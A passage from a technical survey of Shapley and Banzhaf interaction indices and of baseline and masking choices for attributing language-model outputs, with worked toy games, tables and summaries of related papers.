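The weight w(S) determines how much an error on S counts, and the empty set's score is the starting value b. The solution is Faith-Banzhaf if all coalitions have equal weight, and Faith-Shap if they have the Shapley weights and the fit must be exact for the empty and full inputs. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this least-squares type that satisfies the four extended axioms. If 2-efficiency replaces efficiency, Faith-Banzhaf is the only such index.

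At order 2, their formulas simplify. Each single player or pair keeps its own dividend, and each larger set T, with t members, changes the scores of its members and pairs as follows:

| Index | Added to each pair in T | Added to each single player in T |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 6 · d(T) / [t(t + 1)] | −2(t − 2) · d(T) / [t(t + 1)] |
| Faith-Banzhaf | d(T) / 2^(t−2) | −(t − 2) · d(T) / 2^(t−1) |

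In the three-word game, Faith-Shap adds 3 to each pair's score and subtracts 1 from each word's score. The pair additions sum to 9, and the subtractions bring the total down to 6. A word's score, including any minus sign, is therefore a coefficient in a formula and does not measure the effect of the word by itself.

### The three-word game at order 2

| Index | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | Sum |
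|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 8.5 |
| Shapley-Taylor | −1 | −2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Faith-Shap | −2 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Faith-Banzhaf (b = 0.75) | −2.5 | −3.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

All five indices assign the strongest interaction to "never" and "fails". Their scores for the single words differ more. For "never", the Faith-Shap score is −2, while the Shapley value is 1.

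Adding pairs makes the fit much better. Over all eight coalitions, R² is 0.49 for Shapley-Taylor, 0.74 for Faith-Shap and 0.81 for Faith-Banzhaf, compared with 0.23 for the best additive fit. Faith-Banzhaf necessarily has the highest R² because it minimizes the error that R² measures. The gap between the two efficient indices, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, is more informative. Shapley-Taylor predicts the empty input, the single words and the full phrase exactly, but it is off by 2 on every two-word version. Faith-Shap is off by 1 on each one-word and two-word version. Faith-Shap is therefore the better choice here for studying the effect of deleting one word from the phrase.

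### How much of the input surrounds the pair?

The pair scores differ because the indices are based on different assumptions about which other players are present. If every other player is present with probability p, the expected derivative of a pair is the sum of d(T) · p^(t−2) over the sets T that contain it. Marichal and Mathonet derive this as a weighted Banzhaf interaction index. The index is 2 + 6p for "never" and "fails" and −2 + 6p for each of the other pairs.

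| Probability p of keeping the third word | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 (dividends) | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| 0.5 (Banzhaf interaction) | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| near 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

The other indices average over p, the probability that each other player is present. Shapley interaction weights all values of p from 0 to 1 equally. At order 2, Shapley-Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − p), which favors nearly empty inputs, and Faith-Shap uses 6p(1 − p), which favors half-full ones. None of them favors nearly complete inputs, which may matter most to someone interpreting an ordinary prompt. To focus on those, the analyst can set p to 0.9, as with single scores, or use the derivative with all other players present, which extends leave-one-out to pairs. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli,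 Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) calls this derivative the Co-Möbius transform.

### Needed together or redundant

Each document's individual Shapley score is the same whether the answer needs all three documents or any one of them, but the Shapley interaction score of each pair is +1/2 in the first case and −1/2 in the second. As with dividends, a negative score indicates redundancy.

A case in between, where any two of three documents are enough, separates the indices further.

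| Game | Shapley-Taylor, each document | Shapley-Taylor, each pair | Faith-Shap, each document | Faith-Shap, each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | 0 | 1/3 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Any two suffice | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Any one suffices | 1 | −2/3 | 5/6 | −1/2 |

Shapley-Taylor gives identical scores in the first two games. In both, a single document has value 0 on its own, so the pairs must share the total of 1 equally. These scores therefore don't show whether the answer would survive the loss of a document. Faith-Shap distinguishes all three games, but in the first it gives each document a negative score, even though adding a document never lowers v.

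Dhamdhere and colleagues argue that the zero for every pair in the middle row is misleading, because a majority vote is entirely a matter of interaction. They are discussing Shapley interaction, which gives the same pair scores as Faith-Shap in these games. In Marichal and Mathonet's analysis of the same game, a pair's score is 1 − 2p if the third player is present with probability p. The score is +1 when the third player is absent, because a majority then requires both of the others, and −1 when it is present, because either of them is enough. The zero is correct as an average of these two values, but it conceals two strong effects. Shapley interaction also gives a score of −2 to all three players together, but an index of order 2 leaves that out.

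### Eleven people and one task

Tsai and colleagues compare the indices on a game in which 11 people work on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses p through friction. Here p is a fixed cost and not the probability of the earlier tables. The value function is 0 for fewer than two people and otherwise

v(S) = |S| − p · C(|S|, 2)

They argue that a sensible explanation would give each person about 1 and each pair about −p.

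| Index | Each person, p = 0.1 | Each pair, p = 0.1 | Each person, p = 0.2 | Each pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 1.08 | −0.21 |

With p = 0.1, the indices disagree even on the sign of the pair effect, because the pair's discrete derivative depends on how many other people are present. When no one else is there, two people together raise the value from 0 to 1.9. If one other person is already there, the derivative is −1.1, because either newcomer is enough to get the task started. With two or more others present, it is −0.1, which comes only from friction.

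| Others present | Derivative of the pair | Shapley-Taylor weight | Shapley interaction weight | Faith-Shap weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 18.2% | 10% | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| 1 | −1.1 | 16.4% | 10% | 8.2% | 1.8% |
| 2 to 9 | −0.1 | 65.5% | 80% | 87.3% | 98.0% |
| Weighted average | | 0.1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Shapley-Taylor gives 18% of the weight to the empty coalition, where the pair behaves differently from how it behaves in almost every other coalition. The problem is worse with p = 0.2. All 11 people together are then worth 11 − 0.2 · 55 = 0, and one person alone is also worth 0. By efficiency and symmetry, every Shapley-Taylor score must be zero, even though groups of two to ten people produce a positive value.

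Tsai and colleagues conclude that the interaction distribution axiom harms both levels of the explanation. The single scores ignore all larger coalitions, and the pair scores then absorb effects they can't represent. Their example supports this, but it also suits their own index, because the game is a polynomial of order 2 apart from the rule about lone workers, and a polynomial fit of order 2 is almost bound to recover it.

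In a second example, 11 family members can each earn 3 units from a wind turbine. Construction gets cheaper per turbine as more members take part, so cooperation should have a positive effect. However, a lone member can use the family's existing turbine for free. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07 and Faith-Banzhaf 0.09, while Shapley interaction gives −0.12 and Shapley-Taylor −0.29. A special case for the smallest coalitions again reverses the sign of the last two indices. This matters for language models because a prompt with only one or two words left may well produce an output that has little to do with the full text.

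### The case for Shapley-Taylor

Dhamdhere and colleagues want an individual player's score to describe only that player. Their axiom ensures that a score below the highest order reflects only interactions of its own size. They acknowledge that scores of the highest order also include the effects of larger sets, and recommend a higher maximum order where this matters, although this makes the explanation longer.

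"The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index" illustrates the benefit of its index with a model that adds 1 for each of three features and c more when all three are present. One would expect each feature to get 1 and the pairs to share c, and Shapley-Taylor gives these scores. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2, for a total of 3c/2. Subtracting half of each pair's score from the Shapley values of its two members restores the correct sum of 3 + c, but leaves each feature with 1 − c/6. (The paper prints 1 − c/3, which would not give the right sum.) If c is 12, each feature gets −1 even though it adds 1 on its own.

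Faith-Shap gives each feature the same −1, so the objection applies to it too. It does predict better overall than Shapley-Taylor. For c = 12, Faith-Shap is off by 2 on each of the six coalitions of one or two features, while Shapley-Taylor is off by 4 on each of the three pairs. But a reader who sees "−1" next to a feature will probably think the feature lowers the output, so Shapley-Taylor is safer if people will read the single scores without the rest of the table.

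The Shapley-Taylor index has also been easy to extend. In *Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index*, Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) adapt it to inputs whose parts form a network, such as the atoms of a molecule. They replace the value of a disconnected coalition with the sum of the values of its connected pieces, then apply the Shapley-Taylor formula, so the model never has to process disconnected pieces together. The same method could be applied to text by treating neighboring words as connected, but it would rule out direct interactions between distant words unless the words between them are also present.

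### Reporting the dividends themselves

A more radical answer is to report every dividend without distributing any of them. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) emphasizes that only dividends reproduce the model's output on every masked version of the input. Dividends also satisfy both of the competing axioms. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) lists efficiency, linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, the recursive axiom and interaction distribution among their properties. This is consistent with the uniqueness result for Shapley interaction, which also requires single-input scores to be Shapley values.

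The drawback is length, since ten players have 1,023 dividends. Supporters reply that most are negligible. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) reports that in trained networks most dividends were close to zero and only a few were large. The list can still be long when inputs are redundant. For example, if any one of three documents suffices, all seven dividends are 1 or −1. Some researchers therefore add "OR" interactions, which take effect when at least one member of a set is present. A single OR interaction of 1 completely describes the three-document game.

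*Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) describes a method that divides the output between the two kinds by minimizing the sum of their absolute values. The resulting explanation is shorter, but it depends on an optimization as well as on the game, and it lacks the uniqueness that made dividends attractive.

Noise is a more serious problem. The same paper warns that a small error in the model's output can greatly change the interactions of large sets. The dividend of ten players adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, the dividend's error has a standard deviation of 0.32. A Banzhaf interaction score for two of the ten players uses the same 1,024 outputs but averages them, so the standard deviation of its error is only about 0.001.

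Dividends also measure how inputs interact when the rest of the prompt is absent. A reader who sees only the −2 for "never" and "impress" would miss that the two words reinforce each other in the full phrase.

### From Shapley values to dividends

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) connects the two extremes with n-Shapley values, where n is the order, not the number of players. The largest sets receive their Shapley interaction scores, and the scores of smaller sets are corrected so that all the scores add up to the output. At order 2, this correction subtracts half of each pair's score from the score of each member, as described above. Higher orders use further Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins with 1, −1/2 and 1/6.

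| Order | never | fails | impress | never, fails | never, impress | fails, impress | all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 | 2 | | | | |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | |
| 3 (dividends) | −1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 | 6 |

Moving from order 2 to order 3 adds 6 · 1/6 = 1 to each word's score and subtracts 6 · 1/2 = 3 from each pair's score. The order-2 scores match Faith-Shap's only because no set of four or more players has a nonzero dividend in this game. For a set of four, n-Shapley values give each pair 1/3 of the dividend, while Faith-Shap gives it 3/10.

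The score of "never" and "impress" is 1 at order 2 and −2 at order 3. A report that calls this pair "positive" or "negative" is therefore incomplete without the index and the order.

### Choosing an order

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that under suitable value functions, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all equal the dividends if the order is at least as high as the largest interaction in the model. They agree because they differ only in how they handle the dividends of sets larger than the order. If Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap clearly disagree at order 2, the input contains joint effects of three or more players, and the analyst should raise the order or report that pairs do not explain everything. Agreement is weaker evidence that such effects are absent, because the effects of several large sets can cancel out.

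Bordt and von Luxburg also measure the average size of a model's interactions, weighting each set by the absolute value of its dividend. In the three-word game, this average is 35/17, or about 2.1 words. Among the classifiers they tested, one that predicts from the most similar training examples had very high averages, yet it is easy to explain by showing those examples. A model that would need a high-order index may therefore have a simple explanation of another kind.

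In practice, the number of scores and the noise in their estimates limit the order. Thirty words have 465 scores up to order 2 and 4,525 up to order 3. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) shows that the error of a common estimator can grow rapidly with the order. Bordt and von Luxburg tested a function with a single interaction, estimating v from up to a million samples. They could estimate an interaction of three features precisely, but with seven features they could only detect that an interaction existed. With too few samples, the estimates showed false effects for smaller sets of features.

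A reasonable procedure is to start with order 2, measure how well the scores predict the model's output on the versions of the input that matter, and raise the order only if the fit is poor. Faith-Banzhaf is the natural choice if those versions are random masks, and Faith-Shap if the scores must also add up to the full output. A Banzhaf or Shapley interaction score is enough to test whether two documents are redundant, preferably with a p that matches how much of the prompt will normally be present.

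### Can people read the scores?

The few user studies are discouraging. In a test of *FINCH* (2025), a tool that displays how features interact, all the participants, who had a lot of experience with machine learning, struggled with the display of interaction effects. Three eventually felt they understood it. In the study behind *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to end users, only a few participants could correctly interpret a heat map of two interacting features.

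Users' confidence isn't good evidence that they understand an explanation. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) tested 20 participants on explanations that score only single features. Fifteen found the second of two cases easier than the first, but none of them answered the questions about the second case correctly.

None of these studies tested pair scores for words. Such scores may be easier to understand, because readers already know that "not" changes the meaning of "good". In movie reviews, Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the interaction in the negation "won't be disappointed" equaled 78% of the total change in the model's score. Tsai and colleagues found an interaction of 0.818 for "never forgot" in a positive review.

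The sign of an interaction can still be misread. In a negative review, Tsai and colleagues' method gave "appalling" and "waste" an interaction of +0.357. When two words each lower the score, a positive interaction usually means that the second adds little once the first is present, not that the model read the phrase as praise.

A shorter explanation may help readers more than a better index. *shapiq* warns of "information overload" when plots show high-order interactions, and participants in the *EUCA* study wanted the system to suggest which pairs to look at. *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations* (Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken, 2024) divides the features into groups whose members interact significantly and gives each group one score. It reports explanations that are more accurate than SHAP's and easier to interpret than n-Shapley values. However, a group's score does not show whether its members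 reinforce or duplicate each other. For a prompt, a short list of the strongest pairs would keep that information if it included the model's outputs with both inputs, each one alone, and neither. Readers could then check the sign of each interaction themselves.

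## How much does the answer depend on what replaces a missing input?

Every rule so far needs the model's output for inputs with some words missing, so the scores depend on the baseline. Suppose the values in the three-word game come from deleting the absent words, and the analyst then switches to filling each gap with words that are likely there according to a language model. "Rarely" and "seldom" fit well before "fails to impress", so the value of "fails" and "impress" together might rise from −2 to 1. The other values would probably change too, but this example holds them fixed.

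| Rule | never | fails | impress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 → 2 | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |
| Shapley | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0.5 | 2 → 2.5 |
| Banzhaf | 0.5 → −0.25 | −0.5 → 0.25 | 1.5 → 2.25 |

Using a new baseline for one of the eight coalitions swaps the ranks of "never" and "fails" under all three rules, whereas switching from Shapley to Banzhaf values did not change the ranking. The new baseline also changes the sign of the Shapley interaction score of "never" and "impress", from 1 to −0.5.

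### The axioms hold for the game

As the loan example showed, the dummy axiom guarantees zero attribution only to inputs that never change v, and whether an input changes v depends on how the analyst built v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) points out that Shapley's theorem concerns only v, while an explanation involves both v and the model f.

Some values of v may not come from the model. Wang and Jia (2026), in *EnsembleSHAP*, study classifiers that take a majority vote over random subsets of k words. A coalition with fewer than k words has no such subset, so they set its value to the chance level, 1 divided by the number of classes. They need this assumption only for a theoretical comparison with their own score, which takes less computation. But if k were half the words in the input, nearly half the weight in a word's Shapley value would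 fall on differences between two assumed values, and those differences are all zero.

### Fixed, random and conditional baselines

Sundararajan and Najmi distinguish three ways to build v. Below, x is the input to explain and x′ is another input.

- Fixed baseline: v(S) is the model's output when the players in S keep their values from x and all others take their values from one chosen x′.
- Random baseline: v(S) is the average of that output over many x′ drawn from a dataset.
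- Conditional expectation: v(S) is the model's average output over those inputs in the dataset that agree with x on every player in S.

The random baseline combines parts of two inputs, while the conditional version uses only inputs that occur in the data. The two methods are equivalent if the players are statistically independent, but words in a sentence depend on each other.

Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with a model that has two features, a and b. The model returns b² and does not use a. In the data, (a, b) is (1, 1) or (1, 2) about equally often, and very rarely (5, 5). The model returns 25 for the input (5, 5), compared with an average of about 2.5. The last column adds a fixed baseline of (1, 1) for comparison.

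| Features present | Conditional | Random baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| a | 25 | 2.5 | 1 |
| b | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| a and b | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Shapley value of a | 11.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of b | 11.25 | 22.5 | 24 |

In the conditional game, knowing that a is 5 reveals that b is 5 too. Feature a therefore adds 22.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so it gets half the credit for an output it cannot affect. Because a changes v, this doesn't violate the dummy axiom. An auditor who read the scores as facts about the model would wrongly conclude that the model uses a.

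The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease would progress. The model used three of the ten features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The other seven features had fixed-baseline scores of zero but nonzero conditional scores.

Conditional scores are also fragile when data are sparse. If each of a patient's ten values occurs nowhere else in the data, any one of them identifies the patient, and all ten features get equal scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the records is enough to cause this. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be. Text is sparser still, since even a few words in fixed positions may match nothing else in a large collection. In practice, an analyst who wants conditional scores for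 a prompt needs a second model to generate the missing words.

Sundararajan and Najmi also argue that conditional scores violate linearity. If each model's players are only the features it uses, feature b gets 22.5 for the model b², nothing for the model that returns a, and 13.25 for the sum of the two models. This objection is weaker because the scores add up correctly when both features are players in every game. Feature b then gets 11.25 for the first model and 2 for the second. Scores from several models should therefore be computed with the same players before they are added.

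They prove that fixed-baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and two further conditions, all stated for f itself. First, if the model's output never decreases as a feature increases, raising that feature must not lower its score. Second, scores must not depend on the choice of units, such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. Neither condition is very relevant to words, which have no units and usually no order. The theorem also takes the baseline as given, so it doesn't help the analyst choose one.

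### Two questions about correlated inputs

Supporters of conditional values want to keep the inputs realistic. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that splicing makes sense only for independent features and otherwise produces inputs unlike any real data, such as an image of a digit with missing pixels taken from other digits. It develops two alternatives, a generative model that learns to fill in the missing part and a model that learns to predict v(S) directly. Covert and colleagues add that conditional removal is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability.

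The opposing view favors "interventional" values, for which the analyst sets absent features without regard to their correlation with the present ones, as with fixed and random baselines. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, makes the causal case for these values. In Sarpong and Commey's summary, conditional values conflate association with causation, so interventional values are better in almost all cases. Sarpong and Commey also describe the contrary position of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who worked on risk management and warned that unrealistic inputs can produce implausibly large scores for strongly correlated features.

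The two sides are answering different questions. Suppose a model screens reference letters, returning 1 for letters that contain "she" and 0 for letters that contain "he". It doesn't use the first name. Half the letters are about women, and the name always matches the pronoun. For a letter about Mary, the random baseline gives "she" 1/2 and "Mary" 0, while the conditional version gives each 1/4. Someone who wants to know whether deleting names would make the screening fairer needs the random baseline, because its 0 for "Mary" reflects the fact that deleting names would change nothing. The conditional version suits someone who wants to know which words carry the information behind the decision.

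*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) likewise concludes that neither version is right in general and that the choice should depend on the application. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes a case in which researchers used gene expression to study the biology of a blood cancer, and conditional values identified more of the true underlying variables.

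Kumar and colleagues regard the choice between conditional and interventional values as a dilemma. Conditional values need an additional model of how the features relate, while interventional values require out-of-distribution inputs, unlike those the model was trained on. Someone interpreting a language model usually wants to know what the model does rather than how the words relate statistically. That favors interventional values, but it makes the quality of the altered text a serious concern.

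### Baselines as contrasts

A fixed baseline can be a complete sentence. In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) explain FinBERT, a model that scores the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. It gives a sentence reporting strong earnings for the quarter a score of 0.94. They wrote a neutral sentence as the baseline, "The company reported financial statement for this year", which scores −0.04. The Shapley values are 0.95 for "strong", 0.05 for "earnings" and −0.02 for "for this quarter". They sum to 0.98, the difference between the two sentences' scores. "The company reported" has a value of 0 because it appears in both sentences.

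Chen and Guo prove that a phrase cannot get a negative score if it raises the output, compared with its replacement, in every context. Their baseline replaces "strong" with nothing. If it used "weak" instead, the score would measure the contrast between strong and weak earnings, which is a different and possibly more useful quantity. Sundararajan and Najmi recommend taking advantage of this choice of baseline. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline can include the applicant's own age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

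Handwritten contrasts suit people's preference for contrastive explanations. They are practical for a short sentence but take a lot of work for a long prompt, because every mixture of the two texts should make sense. Even in Chen and Guo's example, one mixture contains the ungrammatical phrase "strong financial statement".

### Five ways to remove a word

Automatic methods differ in what they do to the rest of the text.

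| Method | Grammar | Positions of the other tokens | Familiarity to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | may break, or yield a fluent sentence with another meaning | later tokens move forward | ranges from ordinary text to word salad |
| Mask token | leaves a visible gap | unchanged with one mask per token | familiar only after training on masks |
| Padding, space or zero vector | leaves an unexplained gap | unchanged with one filler per token | mostly unfamiliar in mid-sentence |
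| Sampled replacement | mostly intact | can shift if the new word has more or fewer tokens | close to ordinary text |
| Attention masking | the word stays, but other tokens cannot read it | unchanged | ordinary tokens, unusual attention pattern |

Deleting "never" from the film review phrase leaves "fails to impress", which is grammatical but has the opposite meaning. In other cases, deletion often leaves a fragment. *COFT* (2026), a method for reducing the influence of sensitive words on a model's reasoning, avoids deletion because it changes the syntax and the pattern of attention (which tokens draw information from which). It replaces each removed token with a single mask, so all other tokens keep their positions. It also avoids substituting another word, such as a different nationality, because that adds new content.

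*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) leaves the text unchanged and blocks all attention to the "removed" tokens. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) describes a version of this technique that sets the attention weights of those tokens to zero and rescales the others to sum to 1. Both methods preserve token positions and avoid running the tokenizer again, but few models have learned to process text with tokens masked this way.

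Replacing characters before tokenization can change how the rest of the input is split into tokens. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured this effect in DNA models by replacing single letters of a sequence with N, for "unknown". DNABERT-2 groups several letters into one token, and masking 20 to 50 letters broke up these groups, so the input grew to between 1.28 and 1.67 times as many tokens. HyenaDNA uses one token per letter, so its input stayed the same length. For DNABERT-2, masking therefore both removed evidence and changed how the remaining sequence was divided. Typing a placeholder word into a prompt can have a similar effect.

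Sampled replacement gives the most natural text. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) uses BERT, a model trained to predict missing words, to list possible replacements for a removed word. The method runs the explained model on the text with each candidate and averages the outputs, weighted by the probability BERT assigns to each word. However, BERT's candidates may include the removed word. If BERT assigns "never" a very high probability, removing "never" hardly changes the average, so the word gets little credit even if the explained model relies on it heavily.

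Sundararajan and Najmi give an example of this effect with a model that adds two features, each of which is either 1 or 2. The input has 2 for both. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of the data and the second is 2 in only 10%, the first gets an attribution of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, although the model weights them equally. With sampled baselines, a word's attribution therefore depends partly on how surprising the word is.

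They can also give a word credit for reducing uncertainty. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) analyzes a model that adds two independent features and converts the sum into a probability. If both features have exactly average values, their Shapley values are zero when v is the sum. When v is the probability, with an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the paper's formulas give 0.135 and 0.048. Knowing that a feature is average rules out extreme values, which is enough to change the average probability.

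Sampling is also slow and depends on its settings. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* reports that it took more than ten times as long as the other replacement methods. *Double Trouble* (2021) sped it up by averaging over only BERT's ten most likely words. The faster version's heat maps for movie reviews had an average correlation of 0.72 with the original ones. That is low for two settings of one method, though the paper calls it fairly high.

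Deletion is usually the most sensible choice for whole documents, because a prompt with fewer documents is still an ordinary prompt. No method is clearly best for single words. An analyst should compute the scores with at least two baselines and treat any ranking that changes between them as unsettled.

### Masks in models that never learned them

Mask tokens appeared throughout BERT's training, so BERT treats a mask as an unknown word. Most chat models are decoder-only models, which learn to predict the next token from the preceding ones, and their training doesn't use masks in this way. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that padding tokens and zero vectors don't solve the problem, because these models never learned to treat them as missing information either. The paper's own model was trained on masked text, so a mask token can serve as its baseline.

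Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, take the opposite view. They replace missing inputs with a mask token in 50 open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and InternLM families, and state that this introduces no out-of-distribution artifacts. That is doubtful for models trained to predict the next token. Some may have seen a written mask marker on web pages, but probably in a fill-in-the-blank exercise, which is not the same as missing information.

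Artifacts of this kind can push outputs in a consistent direction. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly finds a tumor in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when irrelevant parts of the scan are blacked out and the tumor is still visible. They measure this missingness bias by how much the distribution of predicted classes differs between masked and complete inputs. Not all of that difference is error, because a prediction should sometimes change when masking removes the evidence for it.

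A bias that depends only on how many words are missing adds the same amount to every Shapley value, so it doesn't change their ranking. This follows from linearity and symmetry, because the bias is equivalent to adding a game in which all words are interchangeable. Suppose each missing word in the three-word game lowers the score by a further 0.5. The Shapley values become 1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 instead of 1, 0 and 2. The ranking is the same, but "fails" no longer has a score of zero, and the total is 4.5 instead of 3. An artifact can change the ranking only if it depends on which words are missing, as it did when only the value of "fails" and "impress" together changed.

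Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the model. Their method, MCal, multiplies the model's class scores by a matrix and adds a constant for each class, which takes 20 numbers for a question with four possible answers. They fit these numbers so that the corrected prediction on a masked input matches the model's prediction on the complete one. They tested MCal on images, tables and medical questions. For the medical questions, they used Llama-3.1-8B and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". Fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words worked better than using one correction for all shares.

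The method takes little compute and can be used with any model that outputs class scores. But its training counts every change of prediction as an error, even when the missing words were the evidence for the original prediction, so it could remove real effects along with artifacts. The added constants depend only on how much of the input is missing, so they shift all Shapley values equally, and only the matrix can change how the inputs rank.

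### What recent tests show

Two tests on current language models give different impressions of how stable the results are. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which proposes a family of gradient-based attribution methods, compared them with other methods by replacing important tokens with zero vectors, then repeated the comparison with padding tokens. One of its methods was best or tied for best in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and for LLaMA and Qwen the order relative to the competing methods stayed the same.

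This is reassuring for comparisons between methods, provided they all use the same replacement, as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also recommends. It doesn't show that the scores of individual words are stable. Both fillers are unusual in the middle of a sentence, so they may also share a flaw. *Jacobian Scopes* avoids start and end markers as fillers because they can attract attention from the other tokens, but Qwen's padding token is also its end-of-text marker.

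Qin and colleagues instead varied the text that stays in every coalition. They treated the words of multiple-choice questions and their options as players, and made trivial changes to the surrounding template, such as changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS". They then compared the largest interactions, which include dividends and the "OR" interactions described earlier. In one example, the interaction of "lay" and "eggs" changed only from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06.

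When a template change altered the model's answer, about half of the large interactions changed sign, and at most 7% kept both their sign and roughly their size. Even when the answer stayed the same, most large interactions changed sign or changed in size by at least a factor of two. Interactions among many words were the least stable.

Qin and colleagues interpret this as hidden instability in how the models reason, but some of the instability may come from the masking. A dividend of many words combines the outputs for all subsets of those words, and most of these subsets produce heavily masked prompts that the models were not trained to handle. A new template could easily change the outputs for these prompts without affecting the answer to the full question. Repeating the experiment with a second baseline would help separate the two explanations. Until then, an analyst should not treat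 a large high-order dividend as a stable property of the question.

### When the same prompt gives different answers

Even with a fixed baseline, v can vary for the same coalition if the model samples its answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) examine in *llmSHAP* which axioms still hold in this case. They define v as the cosine similarity between the new answer and the original one.

| Version | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null axiom |
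|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, new answer for every use of a coalition | no | yes, if measured values match | yes, if measured values match |
| Shapley, one stored answer per coalition | yes | yes | yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window of players | no | no | yes |
| Leave-one-out | no | yes | yes |

Efficiency fails in the first row because the usual proof relies on cancellation. When the scores are summed, each intermediate coalition's value appears with both plus and minus signs. If the model is run again each time, the values differ and leave a remainder. Averaging several answers shrinks the remainder but does not eliminate it. Storing one answer for each coalition and reusing it restores efficiency exactly and needs fewer runs, but Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look less random than it is.

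The conditions attached to each "yes" in the table are important. The null axiom applies only to words that never change the measured value. With sampled answers, almost every word changes it, even one that the model ignores. In a three-player game with independent errors, the score of an ignored word has a standard deviation about 0.75 times that of a single measurement, whether or not the answers are stored. Storing the answers makes the axioms hold for the stored values, but those values still contain the noise. Averaging several answers per coalition before storing the result reduces the noise and satisfies efficiency.

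Naudot and colleagues illustrate the trade-offs by giving GPT-4.1 mini, at a low sampling temperature, lists of four to ten symptoms and asking for a likely disease. As the number of symptoms grew, the stored-answer scores stayed closest to those from fresh answers. Leave-one-out scores fluctuated the most, and scores from windows of three symptoms fell in between. Since they tested only one model, we can infer little about how large the differences would be elsewhere.

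### Does the replacement matter more than the rule?

The most direct comparison uses teams of AI agents, so the players are agents instead of words. In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built teams of four to six agents based on GPT-5.4 and measured how often the teams completed tasks in planning, office work, web research and programming. They compared four interventions on an agent: removing it, having another model predict the effect of removing it, running it on a different model, and giving it an improved prompt.

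The interventions spread the credit very differently. Lu and colleagues measure the spread with a normalized entropy, which is 1 if all agents get equally large scores and 0 if one agent gets everything. These are the results for Shapley values on a planning task set in Minecraft:

| Intervention | Team of equals | Team with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the agent | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Guess the effect of removal | 0.81 | 0.42 |
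| Run it on a different model | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| Improve its prompt | 0.66 | 0.81 |

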